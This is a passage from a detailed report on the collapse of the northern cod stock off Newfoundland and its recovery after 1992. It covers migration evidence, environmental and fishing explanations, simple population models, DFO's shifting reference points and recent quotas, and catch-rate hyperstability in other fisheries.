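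Rose's group had biological evidence too. Cod in very cold water produce antifreeze proteins, which lower the freezing point of their blood without changing its melting point. The gap between the two shows how much antifreeze a fish has. Each year from 1980, researchers collected cod caught in summer off southeastern Newfoundland, kept them over the winter in tanks of local seawater, and tested their blood. Of the 218 fish tested in March and April up to 1991, only 3 had a gap of more than 0.6°C. From 1992 to 1995, 40 of 67 did.

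The change first appeared in cod caught in the summer of 1991, though the water in the tanks was no colder than before. In a separate experiment, young cod from the northern tip of Newfoundland had produced about 50 percent more antifreeze than those from bays farther south. The researchers concluded that northern fish had arrived in the south by the summer of 1991.

The other biological signs that cod moved south are less convincing. Cod that develop in colder water have more vertebrae, and young cod on the northern edge of the Grand Bank averaged 55.02 in 1994, compared with 54.80 in the 1960s. But the 1994 fish hatched in 1990, and Rose and his co-authors acknowledge that a cold year could have raised the count without any movement. The weight of southern cod at a given age also fell by about a quarter in 1991 and 1992, to near the northern level. But Sinclair found that by 1992 seven-year-olds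 in four stocks, including two in the Gulf of St. Lawrence, weighed 52 to 70 percent of what seven-year-olds had weighed in 1978, so the small fish in the south could have been slow-growing local cod.

Tagging could have shown whether the cod moved, but nobody tagged cod in 2J just before or during the supposed move. The antifreeze results and the failure of the northern winter fishery make some movement likely. It is uncertain how much of the northern decline this movement explains, since boats were also catching cod there.

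A shift would have increased the damage from fishing by concentrating cod in or near the areas where trawlers worked. Canadian trawlers were fishing in the corridor, and from 1990 more than 50 European trawlers fished the part of the Grand Bank outside the 200-mile limit. In May 1991, researchers tagged 2,200 cod from a group that was heading towards the limit. Fishers returned only three of the tags, although 15 to 20 percent came back from fish tagged farther north a few weeks later. Rose and his co-authors suggest that the foreign fleet caught the missing fish, as well as many of the cod that disappeared from the corridor after Canada stopped fishing. They mention mass natural death as an alternative but had no evidence of it.

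### Cold water and a changing ecosystem

The sea off Newfoundland was unusually cold while the stock collapsed. Researchers link this to the North Atlantic Oscillation, a measure of the difference in air pressure between the Azores and Iceland, which affects winds, ice and water temperature. The measure peaked in 1989 and 1990 at its highest values in 60 years. According to *Biological response in a changing ocean environment in Newfoundland waters*, many areas in 1991 had their lowest temperatures since measurements began in the 1940s.

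Other species changed as well. Capelin, the cod's main food, left the waters off Labrador, while Arctic cod and shrimp spread southwards. American plaice, a flatfish, declined even though boats caught few of them, which is hard to explain by overfishing.

Rothschild (2007) made the fullest case that a strong environmental change, probably starting in the plankton, drove the decline. He compared the spawning biomass of 11 cod stocks in the Northwest Atlantic and found that most rose together from 1975 to 1985 and then fell together until 1992. When a stock shrinks, the survivors should have more food each and grow faster, but cod kept growing more slowly until 1992, which suggested poor conditions. In 2J and 3K, they were also 10 to 20 percent thinner for their length in 1992 than in 1981 or the late 1980s.

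His case is weaker for northern cod than for neighbouring stocks. He argued that the declines had begun while fishing mortality was low, but he based this on five stocks to the south. For northern cod, he cited a record in which fishing mortality rose steeply from 1988 and the spawning stock began to fall in 1989. DFO's estimate of fishing mortality for the years after 1982 was also more than twice its target.

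Rothschild wrote that nobody knew whether rising fishing mortality had caused the declines, or whether boats had kept taking about the same tonnage from stocks that were already shrinking. He thought the simplest explanation was that the fleets had kept fishing about as hard as before while the stock shrank. But fishing mortality is roughly catchability multiplied by effort, so if effort is constant, mortality rises only if catchability does. His explanation therefore depends on something like the dense packing of cod that Rose and Kulka described.

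Many stocks declined together, but that does not prove that the climate was responsible either. *Large scale synchronous variability of marine fish populations* analysed 22 North Atlantic cod stocks and found that fishing mortality varied over distances and periods as large as those of climate variation. Many countries expanded or restricted their fisheries at similar times, as Canada and its neighbours did when they extended their fishing limits in the 1970s.

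In 2009, Halliday and Pinhorn attributed the declines of the early 1990s in Canadian waters to the North Atlantic Oscillation and not to fishing, according to Rothschild and Jiao's *Characterizing variation in Northwest Atlantic fish-stock abundance* (2012). Rothschild and Jiao's own study used research surveys off Nova Scotia and New England. Among the 35 species that appeared most often in each region, they found that the mix had changed abruptly in the 1980s. Cod, skates and several flatfish declined while herring and dogfish increased. But the change came in 1980/81 in one area and 1988/89 in another, so a single event is unlikely to explain all of it. None of the areas studied was home to northern cod.

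Cold water probably did not kill the cod directly. Hamilton and Haedrich, in *Ecological and population changes in fishing communities of the North Atlantic Arc* (1999), point out that the cold water was patchy and that large areas remained suitable for cod. Haedrich had co-written the 1997 attack on DFO, so he was not neutral, but Rose's group similarly found that in June 1991 the cod in the corridor were in water above 3.5°C, which was warmer than average for that spot. The Resilience Alliance, a research network, notes that Newfoundland's bottom-living fish had survived earlier cold spells without collapsing, although the one from 1984 to 1998 was the longest and most severe since 1950. But the amount of fishing had changed since most of those earlier spells. Cold may have slowed the cod's growth, moved their prey and driven them into places where trawlers could catch them easily.

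### A fixed catch from a shrinking stock

A simple model shows how a stock can collapse under a steady catch, without any sudden change in the sea or the fish:

next year's B = B + r × B × (1 − B/K) − C

Here *B* is the biomass, *r* the highest growth rate, *K* the largest biomass the sea can support and *C* the yearly catch. The middle term is the surplus, which is how much the stock would grow in a year without fishing. It is largest when the stock is half of *K*, where it equals r × K ÷ 4.

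If *K* is 3 million tonnes, *r* is 0.3 and *C* is 250,000 tonnes, the greatest surplus is 225,000 tonnes. The catch is larger than that, so the stock shrinks at every size and has no stable level. These values are illustrative, not estimates for northern cod, although Rose and his co-authors cite simulations that put its historic biomass at 2.5 to 3.5 million tonnes, and the catch is close to those of the 1980s.

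| Stock (tonnes) | Surplus (tonnes) | Loss after catching 250,000 tonnes | Catch as a share of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500,000 | 225,000 | 25,000 | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 50,000 | 25% |
| 500,000 | 125,000 | 125,000 | 50% |
| 250,000 | 68,750 | 181,250 | 100% |

The loss grows each year because the surplus shrinks with the stock while the catch does not. Starting from 1.5 million tonnes, the stock takes 16 years to fall to a million and another seven to fall below half a million, and three years after that almost nothing is left. In the first year the loss is 1.7 percent of the stock, too small for any survey of northern cod to have detected.

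A smaller quota creates a threshold. With a yearly catch of 200,000 tonnes, the surplus equals the catch at two stock sizes, 1 million and 2 million tonnes. A stock above 1 million tonnes moves towards 2 million and stays there. A stock of 900,000 tonnes produces a surplus of only 189,000 tonnes, so it shrinks a little, produces less the next year, and keeps shrinking until it is gone. The threshold exists only because of the quota. If the catch rises, the threshold and the stable level move closer together until they meet at 1.5 million tonnes when the catch is 225,000 tonnes, and above that catch neither exists.

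A worse environment can have the same effect as a larger quota. If *r* is 0.35, a catch of 250,000 tonnes is sustainable, with a stable level near 1.83 million tonnes and a threshold near 1.17 million. If cold water or scarce food then lowers *r* to 0.3, the stable level and the threshold both disappear, and the same catch destroys the stock. In that case the collapse has no single cause, because the stock would have survived either the catch or the poor conditions alone.

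Managers can avoid this kind of threshold by catching a fixed share of the stock instead of a fixed tonnage. DFO's F0.1 target was meant to do this, but a target of this kind works only if the estimate of the stock falls when the stock does. The table compares three ways of setting the catch in the model, with *r* at 0.3. All three allow 200,000 tonnes when the stock is at 2 million.

| How managers set the catch | Stock size below which the stock collapses |
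|---|---|
| A tenth of the true stock | None |
| In proportion to a catch rate that follows the square root of the stock | About 270,000 tonnes |
| Always 200,000 tonnes | 1,000,000 tonnes |

A hyperstable catch rate therefore introduces a threshold into a rule that would otherwise have none. The second row is simplified, because DFO also used its surveys. Actual catches changed little from 1982 to the end of the decade, which is closer to the third row.

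The model does not fit the history of northern cod well. The average catch of about 250,000 tonnes a year in the century before 1950 would have destroyed the model stock. Between 1978 and 1985 the real stock grew from about half a million tonnes to just over a million, while the yearly catch rose from about 140,000 tonnes to 230,000. At those sizes, the model stock produces a surplus of only 125,000 to 200,000 tonnes a year. The real stock must have been more productive than the model stock in those years, and it may have become less productive afterwards.

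The stock's final decline does resemble the model. In Sinclair's figures from the 1993 assessment, the spawning stock fell from 381,000 tonnes in 1988 to 313,000 in 1989, 196,000 in 1990 and 91,000 in 1991, yearly drops of 18, 37 and 54 percent. However, the total catch had dropped to about 150,000 tonnes by 1991, so a fixed catch cannot be the whole explanation. Rising natural deaths or unreported foreign catches could also have sped up the decline.

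If the quota created the threshold, managers could have had some warning, because the share of the stock that boats catch rises throughout the decline. In the model, it is already 25 percent when the stock is at a million tonnes. But DFO's estimates of this share for northern cod were too low until the January 1989 revision.

### A threshold in the biology of the cod

An Allee effect, by contrast, would be a property of the population and remain after fishing stopped. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman looked for weak reproduction at low numbers in their 20 stocks and did not find it. Even a small number of spawners could still produce many potential replacements, so the researchers ruled out a lack of resilience as the cause of the collapses.

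Sinclair's figures for northern cod support this. The last column shows the number of three-year-olds in each year-class divided by the weight of the spawning stock in the year they were born.

| Year-class | Spawning stock (tonnes) | Three-year-olds (millions) | Three-year-olds per kilogram of spawners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 1,379,000 | 1,196 | 0.9 |
| 1977 | 84,000 | 161 | 1.9 |
| 1978 | 157,000 | 361 | 2.3 |
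| 1984 | 386,000 | 130 | 0.3 |
| 1989 | 313,000 | 77 | 0.2 |

Spawners produced the most young per kilogram in the late 1970s, when there were few of them. That number fell sharply in the 1980s, when the spawning stock was several times larger. An Allee effect would have produced the opposite pattern. Poor conditions for young fish could explain the fall, and so could the discarding that Myers and his colleagues suspected.

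The recovery after 1977 also made the situation in 1992 look less dangerous than it was. The spawning stock was then about 80,000 tonnes, close to the 1977 level from which it had rebounded. But total weight did not show how the two stocks differed. Rose and his co-authors attribute the earlier recovery partly to warmer water and to cod that were still spawning off southern Labrador. By 1992 the northern spawners were gone, and few of the remaining fish were older than six. The researchers suggest that young cod may learn migration routes from older ones. If so, a stock could lose the ability to return to its old grounds before its biomass fell to any level that managers were watching.

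The threshold could also lie in the ecosystem. Rothschild cites research from the Gulf of St. Lawrence suggesting that herring and mackerel reduce the number of young cod, and suggests that herring may do this by eating cod eggs. Adult cod eat herring. If fishing removes most of the cod, the herring may increase and eat more of the next generation of cod, which keeps cod scarce after fishing stops.

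These effects may not show up while a stock is still fairly large. In the same model without fishing, adding the depensation that Schijns and colleagues used reduces the surplus once the stock falls below a quarter of *K*, here 750,000 tonnes. Above that size, the model gives identical results with or without depensation, so no amount of accurate data from a larger stock could show which version was right. Below it, the results soon diverge. A stock of 50,000 tonnes takes about 15 years to grow back to 1.5 million tonnes without depensation, but more than 50 years with it.

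## The stock after the moratorium, 1992 to 2026

DFO's scientists now estimate that the spawning stock kept shrinking until 1995, three years after the fishery closed, and it did not reach the level the department calls healthy until 2026. By then DFO had lowered the threshold below which it rates the stock critical, so the rating improved much faster than the number of fish.

### The inshore reopening of 1998

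The survey index had fallen to an extremely low level by 1994 and stayed there. Lilly, Brattey and colleagues (2005) reported in *Évaluation du stock de morue (Gadus morhua) dans les divisions 2J3KL* that offshore survey biomass was still less than 2 percent of its 1980s level. Cod were thinly spread over the old grounds, few young fish were joining them, and few lived past the age of five.

Cod did better near the coast. Some spent the whole year in the bays of southern 3K and northern 3L, and several lines of evidence suggested they were largely separate from the offshore fish. Lilly and colleagues estimated that the spawners in this central inshore area grew from 10,000 tonnes in 1995 to 22,000 in 1998. That year DFO reopened the inshore fishery to boats under 65 feet (about 20 metres). In 2001 and 2002 the boats were catching about 35 percent of these fish a year, and by 2003 the spawners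 were down to 7,000 tonnes. The government closed the fishery again that April, and by the start of 2005 the spawners had recovered to 13,000 tonnes.

These figures imply growth of about 30 percent a year before the reopening, a decline of about 20 percent a year during it, and growth of more than 30 percent a year afterwards. This is the clearest evidence that fishing after 1992 held back part of the stock. But it comes from one small area, where other things also killed cod. In April 2003 large numbers died in Smith Sound, a deep inlet on the east coast, and these fish made up most of the 970 tonnes landed that year.

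The reopening also showed that the offshore survey could no longer serve as an index of the fish supporting the fishery, because the boats were landing inshore fish, many of them older and larger than any the survey caught. The scientists began to assess inshore and offshore cod separately.

### Slow growth and a long pause

From 2006 DFO allowed a limited inshore "stewardship" fishery. Reported catches were 4,436 tonnes in 2015 and about 13,000 in 2023. The spawning stock grew quickly between 2010 and 2016, then changed little until 2024. DFO's scientists calculate that the stock's surplus, the growth available for catching or rebuilding, was close to zero from 2017 to 2024.

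Fishing mortality was low throughout the pause in the stock's growth after 2016. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that it has been below 0.05 since 2004, about a ninth of the rate in the 1980s. The stock roughly doubled between 1978 and 1985 under that much heavier fishing, so reported catches cannot explain the pause.

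### Natural deaths and unreported catches

The scientists attribute most of the delay to natural mortality. They estimate that it rose from below 0.4 to a peak of about 2.5 between 1992 and 1994, when only 8 percent of the fish would survive a year at the peak rate. Since 1995 it has averaged 0.47, at which about 63 percent survive a year, compared with 82 percent at the conventional rate of 0.2.

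These estimates do not show what killed the fish. The model counts any death it cannot attribute to fishing as natural, so its natural deaths can include fish from unreported catches. In 2019, George Rose and Carl Walters argued that unreported landings could account for a large part of the estimated natural mortality. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024) cites their analysis. The scientific review that produced the framework, held in October 2023, could not rule out their explanation.

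A rough calculation shows how large the hidden catch would have to be. It assumes a spawning stock of 300,000 tonnes, about the 2026 assessment's estimate for 2023, with a natural mortality of 0.47 and a fishing mortality of 0.03. If the true natural mortality was 0.2, unreported fishing would have to account for the other 0.27, or about 64,000 tonnes a year, five times the reported catch. If it was 0.4, close to what DFO's earlier model assumed for normal years, the hidden catch would be about 17,000 tonnes a year.

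Boats could hardly have landed 64,000 extra tonnes a year without anyone noticing. They might have landed 17,000 unnoticed, but fishing mortality would still have been only about 0.10, half the old target. Hidden catches are a more plausible explanation for the early 1990s, when surveillance had already suggested that foreign boats were taking more than they reported.

### Scarce capelin

Capelin collapsed in 1991. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024) puts the capelin stock at around 10 percent of its size before the collapse. Cod that cannot find enough capelin grow slowly, and some starve.

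The 2023 review added the yearly acoustic estimates of capelin to the cod model and tested whether they could predict natural mortality. The largest predicted rise came in 1992, and the predictions also followed some of the later changes. In the 2026 assessment, capelin accounts for most of the estimated natural mortality since 2010.

Recent years also fit this explanation. In 2025 the scientists forecast that capelin would decline and allow the cod stock little growth. Capelin instead stayed near its highest level since the collapse, the cod's natural mortality in 2025 was a below-average 0.26, and the stock grew. The match between capelin and mortality is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model that estimates natural mortality already uses the capelin figures. Cod have also been in better condition since 2020, which is independent evidence of better feeding, although their average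 weight at a given age has fallen since 2015.

The case for capelin is weakest during the great peak in cod deaths, because the model's capelin series has no figures for 1993, 1994 or 1995 and so covers only the first year of the peak. Even in years with figures, much of the variation in natural mortality remains unexplained.

### Seals and other predators

Many in the fishing industry have long blamed harp seals. A 2014 study concluded that seals were not a major driver of the cod's biomass, and the 2023 review re-examined that study with an updated model and reached the same conclusion. But the model tracks the stock's total weight, and seals eat many young cod, which add little to that total. Seals could therefore remove many future spawners without much effect on this year's biomass.

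The scientists therefore tried two ways of adding seals to the main assessment model. One used estimates of how many cod the seals ate, with the ages of the cod taken from ear bones in seal diet samples, and the other used the number of seals. Both suggested that seals might matter for young cod. But the estimated effect rose and fell with an index of the region's climate, so the scientists could not separate the effect of seals from that of climate, and they left seals out of the model.

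Fisheries and Oceans Canada again concluded in *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) that seals were probably not a major driver. It noted that other fish, including larger cod, were eating about as much cod as before the collapse, and that this predation could also be limiting growth.

### The evidence for an Allee effect

An Allee effect would make recovery slow even with good feeding and no fishing. The 2023 review looked for one in the relationship between the number of spawners and the number of young. A common form of the curve is

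young = a × S^d ÷ (1 + S^d ÷ c)

where *S* is the spawning stock and *a*, *c* and *d* are constants that the scientists estimate. When *d* is 1, a small stock that halves produces about half as many young. When *d* is 2, it produces only about a quarter as many, and the curve is S-shaped.

The scientists found little evidence for the S-shape and no clear stock size below which reproduction was impaired. They had better data for this test than anyone had in 1992, because the record now included many years of very low numbers and surveys of young cod near the coast. Since 2015 the stock has produced about 80 percent as many young as it did on average before the collapse, from far fewer spawners. If poor reproduction at low numbers were holding the stock back, each spawner would be producing fewer young than before the collapse, not more.

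The test cannot detect an Allee effect that acts later in life. If predators take a larger share of the survivors when cod are scarce, the loss appears in the model as natural mortality. The model used by Schijns and colleagues assumes an Allee effect, so it cannot confirm one. They also suggest that premature reopenings may have slowed the recovery. In the neighbouring cod stock on the south coast, by contrast, other researchers have found signs of an Allee effect.

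### What the assessment measures now

DFO no longer calibrates the stock with commercial catch rates. The 2026 assessment combines these sources:

- the autumn trawl survey from 1983 to 2025, without 2004, 2021 and 2022
- the sentinel survey, in which fishers have set gillnets and lines at coastal sites since 1995
- acoustic estimates of the cod in Smith Sound from 1995 to 2009, with gaps
- two coastal surveys of young cod
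- landings, and the ages of the fish landed
- tag returns up to 2019
- the acoustic survey of capelin.

The sentinel survey's index is itself a catch rate, though the department plans where and how the fishers work. Its trend has recently differed from the trawl survey's, so DFO's scientists let the sentinel survey's catchability vary in the model, which reduces its influence. The trawl survey has also had problems. In 2023 it began about four weeks early in 2J, when more cod than usual were probably still inshore of the survey area. In 2025 the ship made fewer tows than planned and left gaps in 3K.

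Tagging provides a separate estimate of fishing mortality. Researchers release tagged cod, count the tags that fishers return, and correct for tags found but not reported. Suppose boats catch 40 of every 1,000 tagged fish and fishers report three-quarters of the tags. The researchers receive 30 and correctly infer that boats caught 4 percent of the fish. If reporting drops to half without anyone knowing, they receive 20 and infer 2.7 percent. With the same landings, the estimated stock is then 50 percent larger than the true one. The reporting rate therefore has to stay constant for the same reason that catchability does.

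In recent years catches rose but tag returns did not, so the tags implied less fishing than the landings and surveys did. The scientists do not know whether fishers are returning fewer tags, whether too few cod were tagged in the north, or whether the survey is missing fish that now winter inshore or north of 2J. For 2026 they dropped the tag data from 2020 onwards as an interim measure, and the model's estimates became stable. The stable estimates do not show that they dropped the right data, because nobody yet knows which source is biased.

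### How the critical line moved

In 2005 DFO had not set a precise limit for northern cod, though Lilly and colleagues expected it to be above 300,000 tonnes of spawners. From 2010 the department set the limit at the average spawning stock of the 1980s, because that was the last period with a medium supply of young fish. At the October 2023 review it changed the limit to 40 percent of the stock size that would support the largest catch year after year (the biomass at maximum sustainable yield). The scientists preferred this measure because it accounts for how many young the spawners produce and how long those young survive, and because it matches national policy.

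The table shows the effect on the stock's rating. Each limit is the published spawning stock divided by its published ratio to the limit.

| Assessment | Spawning stock (tonnes) | Limit (tonnes) | Stock ÷ limit | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, old model and limit | 411,000 | 790,000 | 0.52 | Critical |
| 2023 review, for the 2021 stock | 368,000 | 317,000 | 1.16 | Cautious |
| 2024 | 342,000 | 276,000 | 1.24 | Cautious |
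| 2025 | 524,000 | 259,000 | 2.02 | Above critical |
| 2026 | 542,000 | 238,000 | 2.28 | Healthy |

By these figures, the old limit was almost three times the new one, but the 2024 assessment describes it as only "roughly 40% higher". DFO first set a line for the healthy zone in the 2026 assessment, at twice the limit, or about 475,000 tonnes.

The limit has kept falling since 2023, although the rule has not changed. Scientists recalculate the biomass at maximum sustainable yield each year, and it drops when natural mortality rises or the fish get smaller. In the simple model used earlier, this biomass is half of *K*, the largest stock the sea can support. If poor feeding lowers *K* from 3 million tonnes to 2 million, the limit falls from 600,000 tonnes to 400,000. A stock that stays at 500,000 tonnes then moves out of the critical zone.

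DFO's scientists warned in 2024 that higher natural mortality would tend to give the same stock a better rating. In 2026 they wrote that the stock's status had tended to improve "more than is supported by changes in absolute biomass alone".

A limit that changes with the ecosystem is still defensible, because if the sea now supports fewer cod, a target from richer decades may be out of reach however little people fish. But Schijns and colleagues argue from their catch record, which goes back to 1508, that a series of poor years can gradually become the standard. They recommend setting the baseline near the start of the fishery.

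### More fish or a lower line

The stock left the critical zone only because the limit was lowered, as the review stated. For 2021, the new model estimated slightly fewer spawners than the old one, but the limit was 60 percent lower. The change also had legal consequences, because federal law requires a rebuilding plan only for stocks at or below their limit, as the Northern Cod Working Group (2023) noted a month after the review.

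The later move into the healthy zone came mostly from growth in the stock, if the latest estimates are right. Between the 2024 and 2026 assessments, the ratio of stock to limit rose by a factor of 1.84. The estimated stock grew by a factor of 1.58, and the lower limit accounts for the remaining factor of 1.16. On a logarithmic scale, which turns the multiplication into a sum, stock growth accounts for about three-quarters of the rise. Even so, the stock needed both changes to reach the healthy zone. *Northern Cod FIP Update* (2024), a set of slides from the fishing industry, put the default healthy line at 552,000 tonnes that year, just above the 2026 stock of 542,000.

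The ratio of the stock to the line rose from 0.52 in 2021 to 2.28 in 2026. Based on the published stock estimates, growth in the stock accounts for about a fifth of that increase, and the lowering of the line accounts for the rest. The stock's share rises to about a third if the comparison starts from the 2026 assessment's lower estimate for 2022.

The growth since 2022 is uncertain because scientists have substantially revised their estimate of that year's spawning stock. They put it at 462,000 tonnes in 2024, 541,000 in 2025 and 284,000 in 2026. The 95 percent confidence intervals of the last two estimates, 433,000 to 677,000 and 198,000 to 410,000, do not overlap. On the 2025 figures, the stock of 2026 is no larger than it was in 2022, while on the 2026 figures it has almost doubled. Most of the difference seems to come from dropping the recent tag data, which lowered the estimates for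 every recent year and so made the growth look steeper.

Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* (2026) argued that the healthy rating did not reflect a meaningful increase in the amount of cod. This is right about the 2023 change but too strong for the years since, unless the 2026 reconstruction is wrong. The department has not yet explained the conflict in its data.

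### Comparison with the 1960s and 1980s

The old limit was the stock's average level in the 1980s, and the 2026 stock is about 69 percent of that. Oceana Canada's *Moving the Benchmark Won't Rebuild Northern Cod* points out that the stock would still be in the critical zone under the old limit.

The comparison with the 1960s is rougher. Sinclair's figures, from the 1993 assessment, put the spawning stock at 1,379,000 tonnes in 1963, and the 2026 stock is about two-fifths of that. But they put the 1984 stock at 386,000 tonnes, about half the 1980s average in later models. Those models assume more natural deaths, so they give higher estimates of past stocks for the same catches. They would probably also give a higher estimate for 1963, which would make the 2026 stock a smaller fraction of it.

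By the 2026 reference points, the stock of the 1980s would also have been rated healthy. It averaged 790,000 tonnes, 3.3 times the present limit, and collapsed within a few years. The rating is based on how many spawners there are now, so a large stock can be rated healthy even under heavy fishing. The risk from fishing is smaller in 2026, because fishing mortality was only about 0.04 in 2025.

### The quotas of 2024 to 2026

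The government ended the moratorium in 2024 on the basis of the new limit. In the March assessment, scientists had estimated a 22 percent chance that the stock was in the critical zone, and a 42 percent chance that it would be there in 2027 even with no fishing. None of the catch levels they tested gave the stock an even chance of growing. Oceana Canada (2024) warned that growth had stagnated and that catches would increase the risk of a decline. In its slides, the industry listed similar concerns, including high natural mortality and poor data on recreational catches, but recommended a quota of 25,600 tonnes. DFO set the quota at 18,947 tonnes.

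The extra risk from fishing at that level was small. Scientists projected that raising total removals from 13,517 to 20,275 tonnes would increase the chance of the stock being in the critical zone in 2027 from 47 to 49 percent. The projections proved too pessimistic, as the stock grew instead.

Fisheries and Oceans Canada doubled the quota to 38,000 tonnes for 2025. Its scientific grounds, given in *Northern cod commercial fishery* (2025), were that the stock had been generally stable since 2017 and was healthier relative to its limit. The limit had fallen again in 2025. Including recreational and other catches, the department authorised 42,867 tonnes. The largest catch its scientists had tested was slightly smaller, at 42,634 tonnes, and they had estimated a 71 percent chance that it would leave the stock smaller by 2028. Reported catches in 2025 were 28,245 tonnes.

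On 12 June 2026 Fisheries Minister Joanne Thompson raised the quota to 59,000 tonnes. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026), the stock was healthy for the first time since 1992, the total harvest rate would be 12 percent, and the decision balanced conservation with economic opportunity. The department held the capelin quota at 14,533 tonnes to protect the cod's food. It gave inshore boats 70 percent of the cod quota and roughly tripled the offshore and midshore fleets' allocation to 11,806 tonnes.

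Harvesting 12 percent of 542,000 tonnes would take about 65,000 tonnes. The table gives the scientists' projections for the nearest case they tested and for two lower ones.

| Total removals each year (tonnes) | Chance of a smaller stock by 2029 | Chance of being healthy in 2029 | Chance of being critical in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 79% | 1% |
| 42,867 | 36% | 68% | 3% |
| 64,301 | 44% | 60% | 5% |

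Oceana Canada (2026) objected that the department was overstating the recovery by shifting its benchmarks and playing down warning signs, such as few older fish and little food. It estimated total removals at more than 65,000 tonnes, including foreign catches and those of a recreational fishery now open seven days a week. Oceans North (2026), another conservation group, had asked the department to hold removals at 42,867 tonnes until the stock had grown for longer. The fishers' union, FFAW-Unifor (2026), welcomed the healthy rating and said that its members had been reporting signs of rebuilding for years. Inshore fishers had disputed the department's optimism in the 1980s, so their agreement now is some evidence for the recovery, though they also benefit from a larger quota.

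The department's harvest rate is moderate by the standards of this fishery. Even if the stock were at the bottom of the confidence interval, 423,000 tonnes, removing 65,000 tonnes would take about 15 percent of it, less than half the share that boats caught in the 1980s. But DFO has not defined a removal reference, the maximum fishing rate that its own policy calls for, so there is no official limit to compare the 12 percent with. The objectors mainly criticize the timing, because the department tripled the quota in two years while its estimates of the stock in recent years were still changing by hundreds of thousands of tonnes.

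### Neighbouring cod stocks

Other cod stocks in the region have not recovered. The south-coast stock has been critical since 2000, and Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates a probability above 99 percent that it is still below its limit in 2026. In *South Coast Cod Stock Deep in Critical Zone*, Ardis (2026) reported in November that preliminary data showed the stock at its lowest level on record. The department blames record ocean temperatures, although its scientists consider the current warm phase favourable for northern cod.

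Cod in the northern Gulf of St. Lawrence have been in the critical zone since 1990. Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026) estimated their spawning stock at 30 percent of its limit in 2025, and the department allows no directed commercial fishery there. Off southwestern Nova Scotia and in the Bay of Fundy, Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026) found 2,666 tonnes of spawners, 24 percent of the limit. Boats there landed 466 tonnes of cod in the 2024–2025 season, the least on record and below their 660-tonne quota.

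## Catch rates in other fisheries

Commercial catch rates often fall more slowly than the stock. Northern cod was unusual, though not unique, because its trawlers' catch rates rose as the stock collapsed.

### 297 catch rates against surveys

The broadest comparison comes from Harley, Myers and Dunn (2001), in *Is catch-per-unit-effort proportional to abundance?* They compiled 297 series that paired catch rates with abundance estimates from research trawl surveys. They fitted each series with the power curve used earlier for the Bonavista corridor, in which an exponent *b* below 1 means hyperstability. Ransom Myers was a leading critic of DFO's cod assessments.

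Random error in a survey can look like hyperstability. If the survey swings while the stock hardly changes, the catch rate will seem not to respond, and a simple fitted curve will come out too flat. The researchers therefore used models that allow for measurement error. They also treated each exponent as a draw from a common distribution, which stops a few noisy series from dominating the result.

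The average exponent *b* was between 0.64 and 0.75 for cod, flatfish and the wider order of cod-like fish. At those values, when a stock loses 75 percent of its fish, the catch rate falls by only 59 to 65 percent. Simulations suggested that the method overestimates *b* by about 10 percent, so the true averages are probably nearer 0.58 to 0.68.

Cod was the least hyperstable group. About 76 percent of its estimated distribution lay below 1, so in roughly one cod fishery in four the catch rate falls at least as fast as the stock. A manager therefore cannot tell from an average which kind of fishery he has. The catch rates were also noisy. Even for flatfish, which had the most precise series, the typical error was about 42 percent of the value.

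### Cod on Stellwagen Bank

Government scientists concluded in 2011 that the cod stock in the Gulf of Maine, off the northeastern United States, was overfished and had rebuilt little since the 1990s. Fishers thought the official estimate was too low, and many people doubted it because crews were finding cod easier to catch. Critics also objected that the scientists had left catch rates out of their model. Earlier assessments had used catch rates for 1982 to 1994, but the scientists stopped extending the series because frequent changes in the fishing rules made later years hard to compare.

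In *The influence of forage fish abundance on the aggregation* (2014), Richardson, Palmer and Smith traced the good fishing largely to Stellwagen Bank, an underwater plateau of 405 square kilometres in a stock area of 52,461. They sorted skippers' trip reports into squares of about 260 square kilometres. One square at the tip of the bank, covering 0.5 percent of the stock area, supplied 12 percent of cod landings in 2005 and 45 percent in 2010. Satellite tracking and observers' records showed the same increase. From about 2007, boats landed more cod per day at sea inside the square than outside it.

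The most likely reason is that sand lance, a small fish that cod eat, became abundant in 2006. Sand lance bury themselves in sand at night, so they stay near shallow sandy ground, which is scarce in the Gulf of Maine. Herring, the cod's other main prey, range much more widely. Survey crews examined the stomachs of the cod they caught. Where cod were eating mainly sand lance, 8 of 34 tows caught more than 100 cod, compared with 2 of 117 where they were eating herring. From 2006 to 2010 the survey caught over ten times as many cod per tow on the bank as in the surrounding water, though it made only ten tows on the bank.

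An index of sand lance accounts for 72 percent of the yearly variation in landings per day inside the square, and the estimated spawning stock for only 25 percent. These figures come from fewer than twenty yearly points, and other things changed at the same time. Fuel became more expensive, which favoured short trips, and the bank is close to Gloucester, the main cod port. In 2006 managers also began to count each day at sea in the western gulf as two, which encouraged crews to target the most valuable and easily caught fish. Richardson and his co-authors think that these incentives drew boats to the bank and that the crowded cod made the trips profitable.

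This is harder for an assessor to correct than ordinary hyperstability. If the exponent *b* is fixed between 0 and 1, a rising catch rate implies that the stock has grown by at least the same percentage. At 0.5, a 20 percent rise in the catch rate implies 44 percent more fish. But the catch rate on Stellwagen Bank rose because the prey had changed, while the stock stayed low and fairly stable. Correcting for hyperstability would have made the error larger. The same problem applies to northern cod if, as Rose and his co-authors argued, cold water and scarce capelin helped crowd the fish into the south.

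### Spawning bass in California

In *The illusion of plenty* (2011), Erisman, Allen and colleagues studied kelp bass and barred sand bass, which anglers catch off southern California. Commercial fishing for both has been illegal since 1953. Party boats take paying anglers to the places where the fish gather to spawn, and about 80 percent of the yearly catch comes in the spawning months.

The researchers compared the catch per angler trip with two measures that do not depend on anglers. Divers had counted adult kelp bass at two reefs since 1974. In 1,086 surveys between 1980 and 2008, biologists had recorded the fish that three coastal power stations drew in with their cooling water. In the power-station surveys, the biomass of both species fell by at least 90 percent.

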